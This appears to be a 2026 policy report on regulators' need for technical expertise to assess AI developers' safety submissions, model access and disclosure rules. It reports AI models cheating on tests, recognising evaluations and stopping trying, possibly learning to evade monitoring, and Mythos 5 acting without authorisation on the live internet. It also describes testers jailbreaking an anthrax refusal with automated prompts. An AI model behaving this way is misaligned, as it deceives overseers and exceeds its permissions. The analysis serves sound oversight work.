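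*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The invented developer likewise inferred low risk from a model's failure on a test.

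The reviewers also disputed the claim that an AI system would need great stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. Thinking of that example takes some knowledge of engineering failures. But a good lawyer might have spotted other problems, such as the missing definition of "severe harm", or the uncertainty over whether "internal deployment" meant use by one laboratory or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

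Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's document by the standard they thought appropriate for a release decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to make that decision or had written it as research. They also praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning more clearly than most developers do. Their criticisms therefore don't show that the model was dangerous or that DeepMind was careless.

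### "None of the participants"

METR's work on Anthropic is a real case similar to the claim about 20 failures. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the company's own tests of independent work had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

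METR asked for more information and found that this sentence left out a good deal, according to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Five of the 16 had first given a less reassuring answer, which Anthropic had disclosed in another document. Anthropic contacted the five and said they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this as a negative response. Anthropic was expected to correct the error.

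The most reassuring answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the probability at 45 per cent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero. The survey's title and introduction also stated that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether to rule out a dangerous level of ability. METR thought this might have influenced employees' answers.

METR graded the reasoning behind five of the report's main claims and found significant problems with three. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research in the months since its release. If it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. When METR separately reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the same model might commit sabotage,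 it also drew some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. A regulator that has to assess a model on the day of its release has no such record.

### Errors on paper and errors in the test

Experts found some of these problems by reading and others only by obtaining the developer's records or rerunning a test. The table below separates the two groups.

| Problem | Example | How experts found it |
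|---|---|---|
| The conclusion goes further than the test | DeepMind's claims about scheming | Reading the published argument |
| The report gives no human comparison | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reading the report and looking up published scores |
| The summary miscounts the answers | Anthropic's staff survey | Getting details from the developer |
| The test is too easy to separate two models | OpenAI's o3 and o1 | Running a harder version |
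| Cheating changes the score | GPT-5.6 Sol | Running the test and examining the attempts |

Reading a reported result is sometimes not enough to check it. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory procedures. A reader would reasonably conclude that o3 was no more capable than o1 in this area. But OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. When SecureBio, the test's creator, made the models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

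OpenAI's report named the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later, so OpenAI had not hidden anything. An expert could have suspected from the two identical scores that the test was too easy to distinguish between the models. But equally capable models would also have scored the same, so only a new test could show which explanation was right.

Cheating is similarly hard to detect in a written submission. If a model cheats in one attempt out of ten, the Code's minimum of five random samples will include a cheating attempt only 41 per cent of the time, and the official still has to recognise it. Supplying every attempt would avoid this sampling problem, but somebody would have to read thousands of pages of computer code and commands, or build software to search them.

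Careful reading takes fewer resources by comparison. The review of DeepMind's argument took about four months of one person's work. If a model report covers three such dangers, reading it to the same standard would take one person a year. The AI Office's 38-person safety team could review about 38 such reports a year if everyone had the right skills and no other duties. Speed is a bigger difficulty. The DeepMind review lasted three months, and METR took about nine weeks to review one section of Anthropic's report, finishing long after the model went on sale.

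Generalists may also find it harder to judge submissions by how thorough they look. A detailed safety argument used to be some evidence that its writers understood the system, because writing one required that understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this evidence is becoming less reliable, since companies work under time pressure and can use AI to generate documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

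Rerunning the test does not answer every question either. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it wanted to know whether training was teaching models to evade the developer's monitoring rather than to behave well. It concluded that a conventional evaluation before release cannot establish this, however well designed, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

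## Does access to the model reduce the need for experts?

An agency with access to a model can check the developer's claims about how it behaves, but someone still has to design and run the tests. An official who doubts the report of 20 failed break-ins could ask for the model and try again. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model when a company's answers fall short. What an agency learns from such tests also depends partly on how much of the model the developer opens up.

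### From ordinary queries to the weights

Skill matters even with the most basic access, where a tester types questions and reads the answers as any customer can. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes four specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute who asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. An official without their training might have asked a few times and recorded that the safeguards worked.

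Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on a released product can also hide its true abilities, and that limits on the number of queries may leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. A developer can solve the first problem by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and by switching off the filters that screen questions and answers. In the invented break-in test, this would have produced 20 real attempts instead of eight.

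A developer can also show testers the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it generates while working on a problem, which helps to explain why it failed. One transcript may show that the model tried several approaches and got stuck, while another shows that it identified the exercise as a test and stopped trying. Someone who saw only the final answers would count both as the same failure. But the chain of thought does not always accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, so testers have to know when to distrust it.

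Charnock and colleagues class all of this as "black-box" access, because the tester sees the text going in and coming out but none of the internal computation. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

"Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model produces a particular dangerous sentence once in every 10,000 responses to the same question. A tester who sees only the responses needs about 30,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding the sentence at least once. With access to the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely the sentence is in a single pass, by multiplying the probabilities of its words. However, the tester must already know which sentence to look for.

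Testers with grey-box access may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. This can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and gives a more reliable estimate of the most a determined attacker could get the model to do.

"White-box" access exposes the model's full internal state, so testers can read and change the numbers it computes as it processes text and look for patterns associated with, for example, lying. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that testers had entirely missed when they looked only at inputs and outputs. The developer can still keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through a controlled connection or on its premises. If it gives the agency a copy of the weights instead, the agency has to run the model and guard it.

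The table below gives a rough estimate of what each level demands of an agency.

| Access | Skill | Computing power | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Writing tests and getting past refusals | Modest, because the developer runs the model | Protecting any methods found for defeating safeguards |
| Safeguards off | The same, plus enough biology or hacking knowledge to judge the answers | Modest for short questions, high for long tasks | Preventing staff or intruders from misusing a model that refuses nothing |
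| Visible reasoning | Interpreting long transcripts, or building software to search them | Slightly more, for the searching | Keeping the company's confidential text from leaking |
| Internals and further training | Machine-learning research | High, because each training run adds to the cost | Preventing testers or thieves from reconstructing parts of the model |
| A copy of the weights | The same, plus engineers who can run a very large model | Very high, because the agency supplies all of it | Protecting the whole model from theft |

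Someone also has to decide which level of access to ask for. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a model with much greater abilities, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the results. To apply that scale, an official has to judge how much more capable a new model is before anyone has tested it properly.

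### Time and money

The Code says that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Developers have often allowed much less. The Institute and Apollo, a private testing organisation, had under a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new methods or repeat a test that went wrong.

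Short deadlines make permanent staff more valuable. A team that already has its tests and software can learn something in five days, while an agency that must first write a specification and hire a contractor will probably learn nothing. Longer access is better, but a developer may change the model during a 20-day test period and release something different from what the testers saw.

Test results also depend on money. In July 2026 the Institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It advised readers to consider the computing budget behind any estimate of cyber risk, and added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An agency with free access to a model but little money to run it could therefore underestimate the risk.

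Submissions can help outside evaluators use this limited time better. When a developer shares its own test results and methods, evaluators have a better idea of where to look and how to interpret a surprising score. In a minimal case, OpenAI once gave METR a simple assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could read this quickly but had no way to check it.

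### Two governments and one model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing and published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star. The Institute has no regulatory power, so Anthropic provided the model voluntarily.

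By May, the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos but still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided a journalist's question about whether it had asked for the model. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission its new GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier welcomed the offer but said the EU had not yet decided which of its bodies would use the model, and he gave no details of how they would keep it secure.

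The comparison is not quite fair to the Commission. Its power to compel access began only in August, so in the spring it was asking for voluntary access, as the British were.

The British had more to offer companies in return for access to their models. The AI Security Institute has 100 or more technical staff and £66 million a year, and says it has priority access to computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its staff, who include former employees of the leading AI companies, tell companies about the weaknesses they find. Xander Davies, who leads one of its teams, told the New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us". A company gets less from giving its model to officials who cannot test it.

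But Anthropic may have had reasons besides expertise for choosing the British. A developer takes a smaller risk by inviting in a body that cannot fine it. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States may also have mattered, particularly for a model with military uses. The Institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

Events since then have weakened the idea that skill guarantees access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September, and the Institute was not among its testers. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of testing before a release. The Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked the companies to let American authorities test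 new models first. Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* covered reports that the Institute would not receive either company's next models.

The EU has made some progress. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos in late May, and the two then spent months negotiating its scope. American restrictions on foreign access to the model caused further delay, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but it did not have Mythos 5.1 either. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

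These were still negotiated arrangements, and they gave a cybersecurity agency access to the models instead of the AI Office, which enforces the Act. The Commission may have bargained harder once it could threaten to use its powers, but its spokesman credited "constructive engagement". According to Uuk, campaigners were still urging the Commission in November to follow its information requests with evaluations. By then it had not publicly announced any evaluation under Article 92.

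An order under the Act would at least not depend on a company's goodwill, but it might fail if the US government opposed it. If the United States again barred Anthropic from sharing a model with foreigners, the company could face an EU order that American law forbade it to obey.

The British government has responded by giving the Institute an additional £120 million in its October budget, nearly twice the Institute's current annual budget, though it may spread the money over several years. The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Britain has no power like the EU's to compel submissions, so it needs testers more than the EU does. Still, the government with the most experience of testing these models has concluded that it needs more capacity.

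### What testing found that documents did not

The Institute tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which takes a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the Institute found that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster. Neither company could have supplied this comparison from its own files, because each tests its own models on its own tasks. A regulator with submissions from both would have had scores from different tests and no way to rank them.

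*Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* (Oral, 2026) reports a more troubling result, published in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's testing. No document written before the test could have contained this finding. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents of its own a few weeks earlier, so the risk was not entirely new, but the Institute's result was independent evidence that the behaviour was not confined to Anthropic's test environments.

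It also shows that access can be dangerous. Even an organisation with specialist staff and a large budget had a model act without permission outside the test. A less experienced agency might not have noticed, or might have caused the kind of incident it was supposed to help prevent.

The Institute's knowledge of the models is also incomplete. The New York Times reported that the Institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, whereas the Institute says its collaborations provide "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if the companies discuss their methods but withhold the details. The AI Act's documentation duties cover these details, so the EU can demand information that Britain has to request, although Britain has more people who could use it.

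### NASA and Toyota's software

In 2010 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began an inquiry that shows what outsiders can learn with full access to a company's software. Toyota had recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers and safety campaigners suspected that sudden acceleration was also caused by the electronic throttle control, which uses software to turn pedal movement into engine power.

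NHTSA did not have the specialists to settle the question, so it brought in NASA engineers with expertise in software, electronics and electromagnetic interference. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and tested the cars' hardware over about ten months. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous high-speed incidents. They added that this did not vindicate the system, because no reasonable amount of testing could prove that such complex software was free of errors. The invented developer should likewise have concluded that its 20 failed break-ins did not rule out a successful one.

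Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that runs inside machines, reached a different conclusion after studying the code as an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a 2007 crash in Oklahoma. A 2005 Toyota Camry had sped out of control, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. In October 2013 Barr testified that the code was defective. He said that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the driver unable to control the throttle, and that the car's safety features would not reliably catch the fault. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory was protected against such errors.

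The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. The verdict does not prove that Barr was right and NASA wrong. The plaintiffs had hired him, Toyota disputed his account, and such a fault would leave no physical trace in a crashed car. The investigations also had different aims, since NASA was trying to explain a large set of complaints, while Barr had to judge whether the software could have caused one crash.

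NHTSA could not have resolved the disagreement between NASA and Barr by demanding more documents, because both had seen the code. To decide whom to believe, it would have needed someone who could follow an argument about corrupted memory. If Barr was right about NASA's mistake, full access to the software did not keep NASA's highly qualified engineers from making a false assumption about the hardware.

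Before the trial, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed NHTSA's handling of the matter. In *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), the committee judged that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation. But it was troubled that the agency could not answer questions about electronics convincingly and had needed so much help from NASA.

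The committee considered it unrealistic for NHTSA to employ people with all the specialised knowledge that the field required, and recommended a standing committee of outside technical advisers instead. It also recommended a review of the expertise and resources that the agency's defect investigators would need. These recommendations support a middle position, in which an agency relies on outside specialists for deep expertise but keeps enough of its own to know when to consult them and what to ask.

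An AI regulator would find this harder than NHTSA did. Toyota's engineers wrote their code line by line, so other engineers could read it. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do. But an AI tester can repeat an experiment thousands of times in a day, which NASA could hardly do with a car.

### Does access create more work than it saves?

Access to the model creates work that an agency relying on documents does not have. Someone must choose the tests, run them, secure the model and explain the results. How much expertise this takes depends heavily on whether the tests find anything.

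When testers succeed in getting a dangerous answer, the result is fairly easy to use. A biologist can confirm that a recipe would work, for example, and a lawyer can then show it to the company. Davies' team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and an official can see that this is a short time without understanding the method. But when testers find nothing, the agency has to know how hard they tried. A weak government test that finds nothing may do harm, because the developer can cite it as official confirmation that the model is safe.

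Access can also save work, because one new test may settle a question that months of correspondence would not, as SecureBio's harder virology test did for o3 and o1. Agencies can share tools too. The Institute has published much of its testing software, including Inspect, which anyone can use for free. A small agency does not need to build everything itself, but it still needs staff who can tell whether a borrowed test suits a new model.

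For simple systems, access can replace most of the expertise. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company that makes it keeps the method secret, but Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the method if the company disclosed it.

Rost thinks the most advanced models are different, because even full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. His framework rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, and he offers its broader patterns as hypotheses. Charnock and colleagues are more hopeful and think examining a model's internals can reveal abilities and behaviour that ordinary tests miss. The two views may be closer than they seem, because examining internals helps only if researchers can interpret what they find.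 The Institute is still studying whether models recognise tests, so even its specialists cannot yet assume that a model will behave after release as it did in testing.

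## When can a regulator rely on what a developer says about itself?

An agency that tested every model itself would need a large specialist staff, so the number of experts it needs depends partly on when it can safely take a developer's word. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a general version of this problem, in which an informed party wants a decision to go a particular way and chooses how much to tell the person making it. Their best-known result is that the informed party will reveal everything, even if no law compels it to. But this result depends on what the decision-maker already knows, so the regulator's own expertise still matters.

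### Why silence looks bad

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a "persuasion game" in which a salesman or a regulated company chooses what to tell a buyer or a regulator. The company may withhold facts or be vague, but it cannot lie. Milgrom suggests that truth-in-advertising laws might prevent lying, or that a product demonstration might expose it. If revealing facts costs nothing and the regulator can tell when the company is withholding something, the regulator's best policy is to assume that whatever is missing is very unfavourable, and the company's best reply is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

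Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the result to Stanford students with an example about grades. Grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. The rest average 2.9, so an employer would assume a grade of 2.9 for anyone who keeps quiet. Everyone above 2.9, such as a student with 3.5, therefore does better by revealing their grade. Once they have all done so, the average for the silent students falls to 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to reveal theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until silence implies a grade of 2.0.

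Unravelling is the best theoretical argument that disclosure can replace technical expertise inside government. If it works, a regulator would need no laboratory, and perhaps not even a very demanding disclosure law. It could announce that it will treat any missing information as bad news, and wait for developers to supply it.

However, the regulator must be able to act on its suspicions. An American drug company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so a company that withholds its trial results hurts only itself. An AI developer can release a model in the EU or California without approval. Officials there can seek a fine if the developer withholds a legally required document, but they cannot treat silence as proof that the model is dangerous.

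The regulator and the developer must also interpret the evidence in the same way. Everyone agrees that a grade of 3.5 is better than 2.9, but METR has pointed out that a fall in a model's reported misbehaviour is not always good news. If the regulator cannot tell good news from bad, a developer can disclose bad news without being harmed by it.

### When the regulator isn't sure that evidence exists

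Unravelling also fails if the regulator does not know whether the developer has any evidence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) wanted to explain why managers are reluctant to reveal information such as earnings forecasts, even when doing so would not change the company's future earnings. In his model, investors cannot be sure that a manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

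AI developers can hide bad results in the same way. A developer that reports no test of whether its model can help make a weapon may never have run one, or it may have run one and disliked the result. A simplified version of Dye's model shows how much such a developer can hide.

Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer has evidence of the true number with probability p. If it has no evidence, it cannot prove that it has none. The developer wants the regulator's estimate of the number to be as high as possible. Let t be the regulator's estimate when the developer stays silent. The developer then gains by showing evidence of a number above t and by hiding evidence of a number below t.

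Some silent developers have no evidence. They make up 1 − p of all developers, and the average safety of their models is ½. Other silent developers are hiding evidence. They make up p × t of all developers, and because their models lie between 0 and t, the average is t/2. A regulator that understands this will set t equal to the average for all silent developers, with each group weighted by its size:

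t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

Multiplying both sides by the bottom of the fraction, doubling everything and collecting the terms on one side gives a quadratic equation:

p t² + 2(1 − p) t − (1 − p) = 0

Its only positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

For example, if p is 0.5, √(1 − p) is about 0.707, so t is 0.207 ÷ 0.5, or 0.41. The table below gives this case and two others. The last two columns are calculated from the sizes of the two silent groups.

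| Chance that the developer has evidence (p) | It hides evidence of safety below (t) | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If p is 0.5, a developer can hide a result well below average, and the regulator will still think its model is only slightly worse than average. If p is 0.99, it can hide only the worst 9 per cent of results, and nine out of ten silent developers are hiding a bad result. If p is 1, t is 0 and every developer discloses, as in Milgrom's game.

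Expertise matters because it changes p, the regulator's estimate of the chance that a test result exists. A generalist may know only that some developers test for a particular danger and others do not, and so put the chance at 50 per cent. A specialist may know that a company could hardly have designed its safeguards without running the test, and so put it at 99 per cent. The company will behave differently only if it realises that the regulator knows this, so an agency benefits from its experts partly through its reputation for employing them.

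Dye (1999), in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found a similar effect among investors who may learn whether a company has received information. The likelier they are to learn this, the less the company withholds. In the simplified model with p at 0.5, developers hide evidence that falls below 0.41, but only evidence below 0.28 if the regulator has an even chance of finding out whether evidence exists. The regulator can find this out without an engineer on its staff, either from an employee of the developer who reports that a test took place or from a rule that makes the company list every test it ran.

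More often, developers report some results and leave out others. In one version of Milgrom's game, the interested party reports the information most favourable to its case and withholds the rest. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 1, and reports only its best score, 0.8. The other four scores must lie between 0 and 0.8, so they average about 0.4, which brings the average of all five to about 0.48. A reader who knows there were five tests can make this correction, but one who believes there was a single test will accept the 0.8 without adjusting it.

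### What a legal duty adds

So far, the developer has been free to stay silent. A legal duty to disclose adds a penalty for hiding evidence, which makes hiding less attractive if the regulator has some chance of discovering it. Suppose p is 0.5 and a fine would hurt the developer as much as a one-point drop in the regulator's estimate. If the regulator uncovers one in ten cases of hidden evidence, the average penalty for hiding is 0.1, and developers hide only evidence with a value below 0.32. If it uncovers half the cases, the average penalty is 0.5 and hiding is never worthwhile.

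A larger fine can make up for a small chance of discovery. In the example, a fine five times as large would stop all hiding even if the regulator uncovered only one case in ten. This is a good argument for replacing expertise with disclosure, because legislators can raise a fine faster than an agency can build a team of engineers. But no fine is large enough if the regulator never uncovers anything, and lawmakers cap fines. SB 53's maximum is small for a company with billions in revenue.

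Disclosure can also harm the developer, for instance by revealing trade secrets to competitors. Smith presents a model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which companies withhold information for this reason even though everyone knows they have it. If safety is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the harm from disclosure equals 0.1 on the same scale, the developer will withhold any evidence that puts safety below 0.2. Knowing that the evidence exists does not help the regulator, but a promise of confidentiality may, because a developer usually risks less by sending its results to an agency than by publishing them.

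A developer that publishes accurate details of its training data under California's AB 2013 may also give copyright owners the material they need to sue. Shen and colleagues put the civil penalty for ignoring the law at no more than $2,500 per violation, and think developers may rationally decide not to comply.

Companies only partly behave as these models predict. Smith cites research showing that American companies frequently redact contracts they have to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse to give amounts, places or dates. But managers also reveal bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for keeping quiet. AI companies may have similar motives. OpenAI and Anthropic both published damaging facts about their own AI models in 2026, though in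 some cases the victims might have disclosed them anyway.

In all these models, the developer cannot fake its evidence. Sanchirico relaxes this assumption in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*. In his model, a company's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the company has behaved. A regulator can rely on evidence that could be faked, as long as faking it costs more than behaving well. Sanchirico argues that evidence nobody can fake is unlikely to be the best choice for a legal system, even when it is available.

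A developer that has monitored its AI agents all year can hand over the logs with almost no effort, while one that has not would have to invent a year of consistent records. An official who demands the logs therefore learns more than one who demands a statement that monitoring took place. However, AI tools are making records easier to invent, and it takes some technical knowledge to judge which kinds are still hard to fake.

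### Letting rivals do the talking

A regulator that cannot question a developer effectively might hear from the developer's opponents instead. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows the subject and the parties' motives, because they can then draw the right conclusion from one party's silence. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, competition is not generally enough, but it works better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, since any fact one side wants to hide is then likely to help the other.

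AI developers have opposing interests on some questions and shared interests on others. A company might tell a regulator that a competitor's safety test was too easy. But if the whole industry uses a test that is too easy, no company gains by pointing this out. Competitors also know little about each other's unreleased models, so they are more useful as critics of published claims than as informers about internal risks. On training data, copyright owners do oppose developers, but they usually lack the facts.

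Food labelling offers an example of relying on competitors to check claims. Shen and colleagues describe how the pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola for misleading customers about the pomegranate juice in one of its products. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own claims that its juice prevented disease. Each company had more reason to check the other's labels than its own. The threat of a lawsuit may deter some false claims even if no competitor sues, but an agency that waits for lawsuits learns only about claims that hurt a competitor's sales.

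### Too much to read

A regulator that assumes any missing information is unfavorable gives developers a reason to send it everything. This does no harm in Milgrom's game, where the regulator can read any amount of information without effort, but a real agency has limited staff and time.

Suppose a developer sends 10,000 pages, one of which reveals a dangerous result, and officials have time to read 500. If they choose pages at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it, so they would probably miss the result even though the developer disclosed everything. An expert would do better because they would know where to look, perhaps in a table of failed test runs near the end. Expertise therefore becomes more valuable when developers disclose more than officials can read.

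Wendy Wagner, an American legal scholar, described a similar problem in 2010, which she called "information capture". She argued that companies and other groups can gain influence over an agency by burying it in information. Agencies that write rules have to consider what participants send them, and participants face few consequences for sending too much. Wagner was writing about rule-making, but too much information can also overwhelm an official reading a safety report, whether or not the developer intends it.

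Companies can also disclose too much out of caution. When American rules began to require food labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the low risk of a penalty for over-reporting. An AI developer could protect itself by listing every danger it can imagine, which would not help the regulator tell which ones are serious.

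Shen and colleagues also note that the 50 different disclosure forms for federal home loans in the United States overwhelm borrowers and fail to curb predatory lending. Regulators are better placed than borrowers because reading disclosures is part of their job, but that was also true of the bank supervisors who received hundreds of reports of broken risk limits from JPMorgan. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by designing submissions that take less skill and time to use.

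### Bright-line rules

A lawmaker could require every developer above a certain size to run a named test and file the result by a fixed date. Officials would then not need to know which tests a careful developer would have run. In Dye's model, the rule raises p, the probability that a developer has a result, to 1 for that test. A developer that files no result has broken the law, and an official can spot this by checking the filings against a list of companies. SB 53's deadlines work in much the same way.

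There is some evidence that generalists can enforce rules of this kind. According to Shen and colleagues, California's privacy agency has brought actions against data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for failing to register and pay an annual fee. An official can establish either breach by checking a register. However, they warn that even these cases can be costly, may fail, and can draw resources away from worse conduct. Someone also has to check compliance. Most requirements of New York City's hiring law were clear-cut, yet the agency still missed many potential problems.

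Writing bright-line rules takes more expertise than writing a duty to disclose everything "relevant". But such rules can greatly reduce the total expertise needed, because a few experts can write a rule that hundreds of officials then apply. The experts have to update the rules regularly. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the company's own tests of independent work, so a law that named those tests would by then have produced reports of little value.

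A clear rule can also fail to cover the danger it was written for. Guha and colleagues list several proposed criteria for deciding which models to register, including the computing power used in training and a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college admissions test. An official could apply either of these without understanding AI. But Guha and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a much smaller model, designed for drug discovery, took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. A registration threshold for general-purpose models would not have covered this one.

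A bright-line rule also cannot ensure that the developer runs the test well. The hypothetical report of 20 failed break-ins would have satisfied a rule that required at least 20 attempts, even though the model had refused 12 of them. Drafters could add, for example, that refusals do not count or that the model must have certain tools. Each addition closes one gap but makes the rule longer and quicker to go out of date.

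### Standard templates

A template such as the STREAM checklist sets out the information that every developer must supply, in a fixed order. Its main benefit is that officials can see what is missing, because a blank box is easier to notice than a subject left out of a free-form report. Officials can also compare answers to the same item across companies or years. Guha and colleagues consider standard terms and formats essential because people learn so much about disclosures by comparing them.

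California's AB 2013 does not prescribe a common format for training-data summaries, which Shen and colleagues consider a serious weakness. The state's earlier privacy disclosures also lacked a standard format, and critics called them "functionally useless". The EU published a template for training-data summaries in July 2025, along with instructions on where and when companies should post them. A year later many summaries still lacked detail, but the template had made it easier for the Commission to see which developers had not published one.

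Nutrition labels have the longest record of any comparable template. Shen and colleagues date their spread in the United States to 1973, when the FDA proposed a standard format. Shoppers can now compare two cereals in seconds, which few could have done from the manufacturers' own descriptions. Making the labels accurate has been much harder. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Guha and colleagues quote a government audit from that year predicting that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

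Both agencies employ many scientists, and a laboratory can measure vitamin C by established methods. They gave up on checking because there were too many products, not because they could not understand the labels. The few developers of the most advanced models make far fewer submissions, so an AI regulator might be able to check a larger share of them. But each check would be much harder, because there is no equally settled method for measuring whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

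Choosing which boxes to put on a template also takes expertise and involves politics. A former FDA commissioner complained that food labels resulted from lobbying and compromise and that almost nobody could understand them. Developers will presumably lobby over AI templates too, and an agency without experts will find it hard to tell whether a company objects to a question because it is impractical or because the answer would be embarrassing. STREAM covers only chemical and biological risks, so regulators would need separate templates for cyberattacks or models that evade human control.

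### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of argument on the developer. The official follows the developer's argument that the model is safe enough, instead of searching test results for signs of danger. A gap in the argument counts against the developer, much as silence does in Milgrom's game. The agency does not have to work out which evidence bears on each risk. It can also save time, because one flawed step may be enough to reject the whole case.

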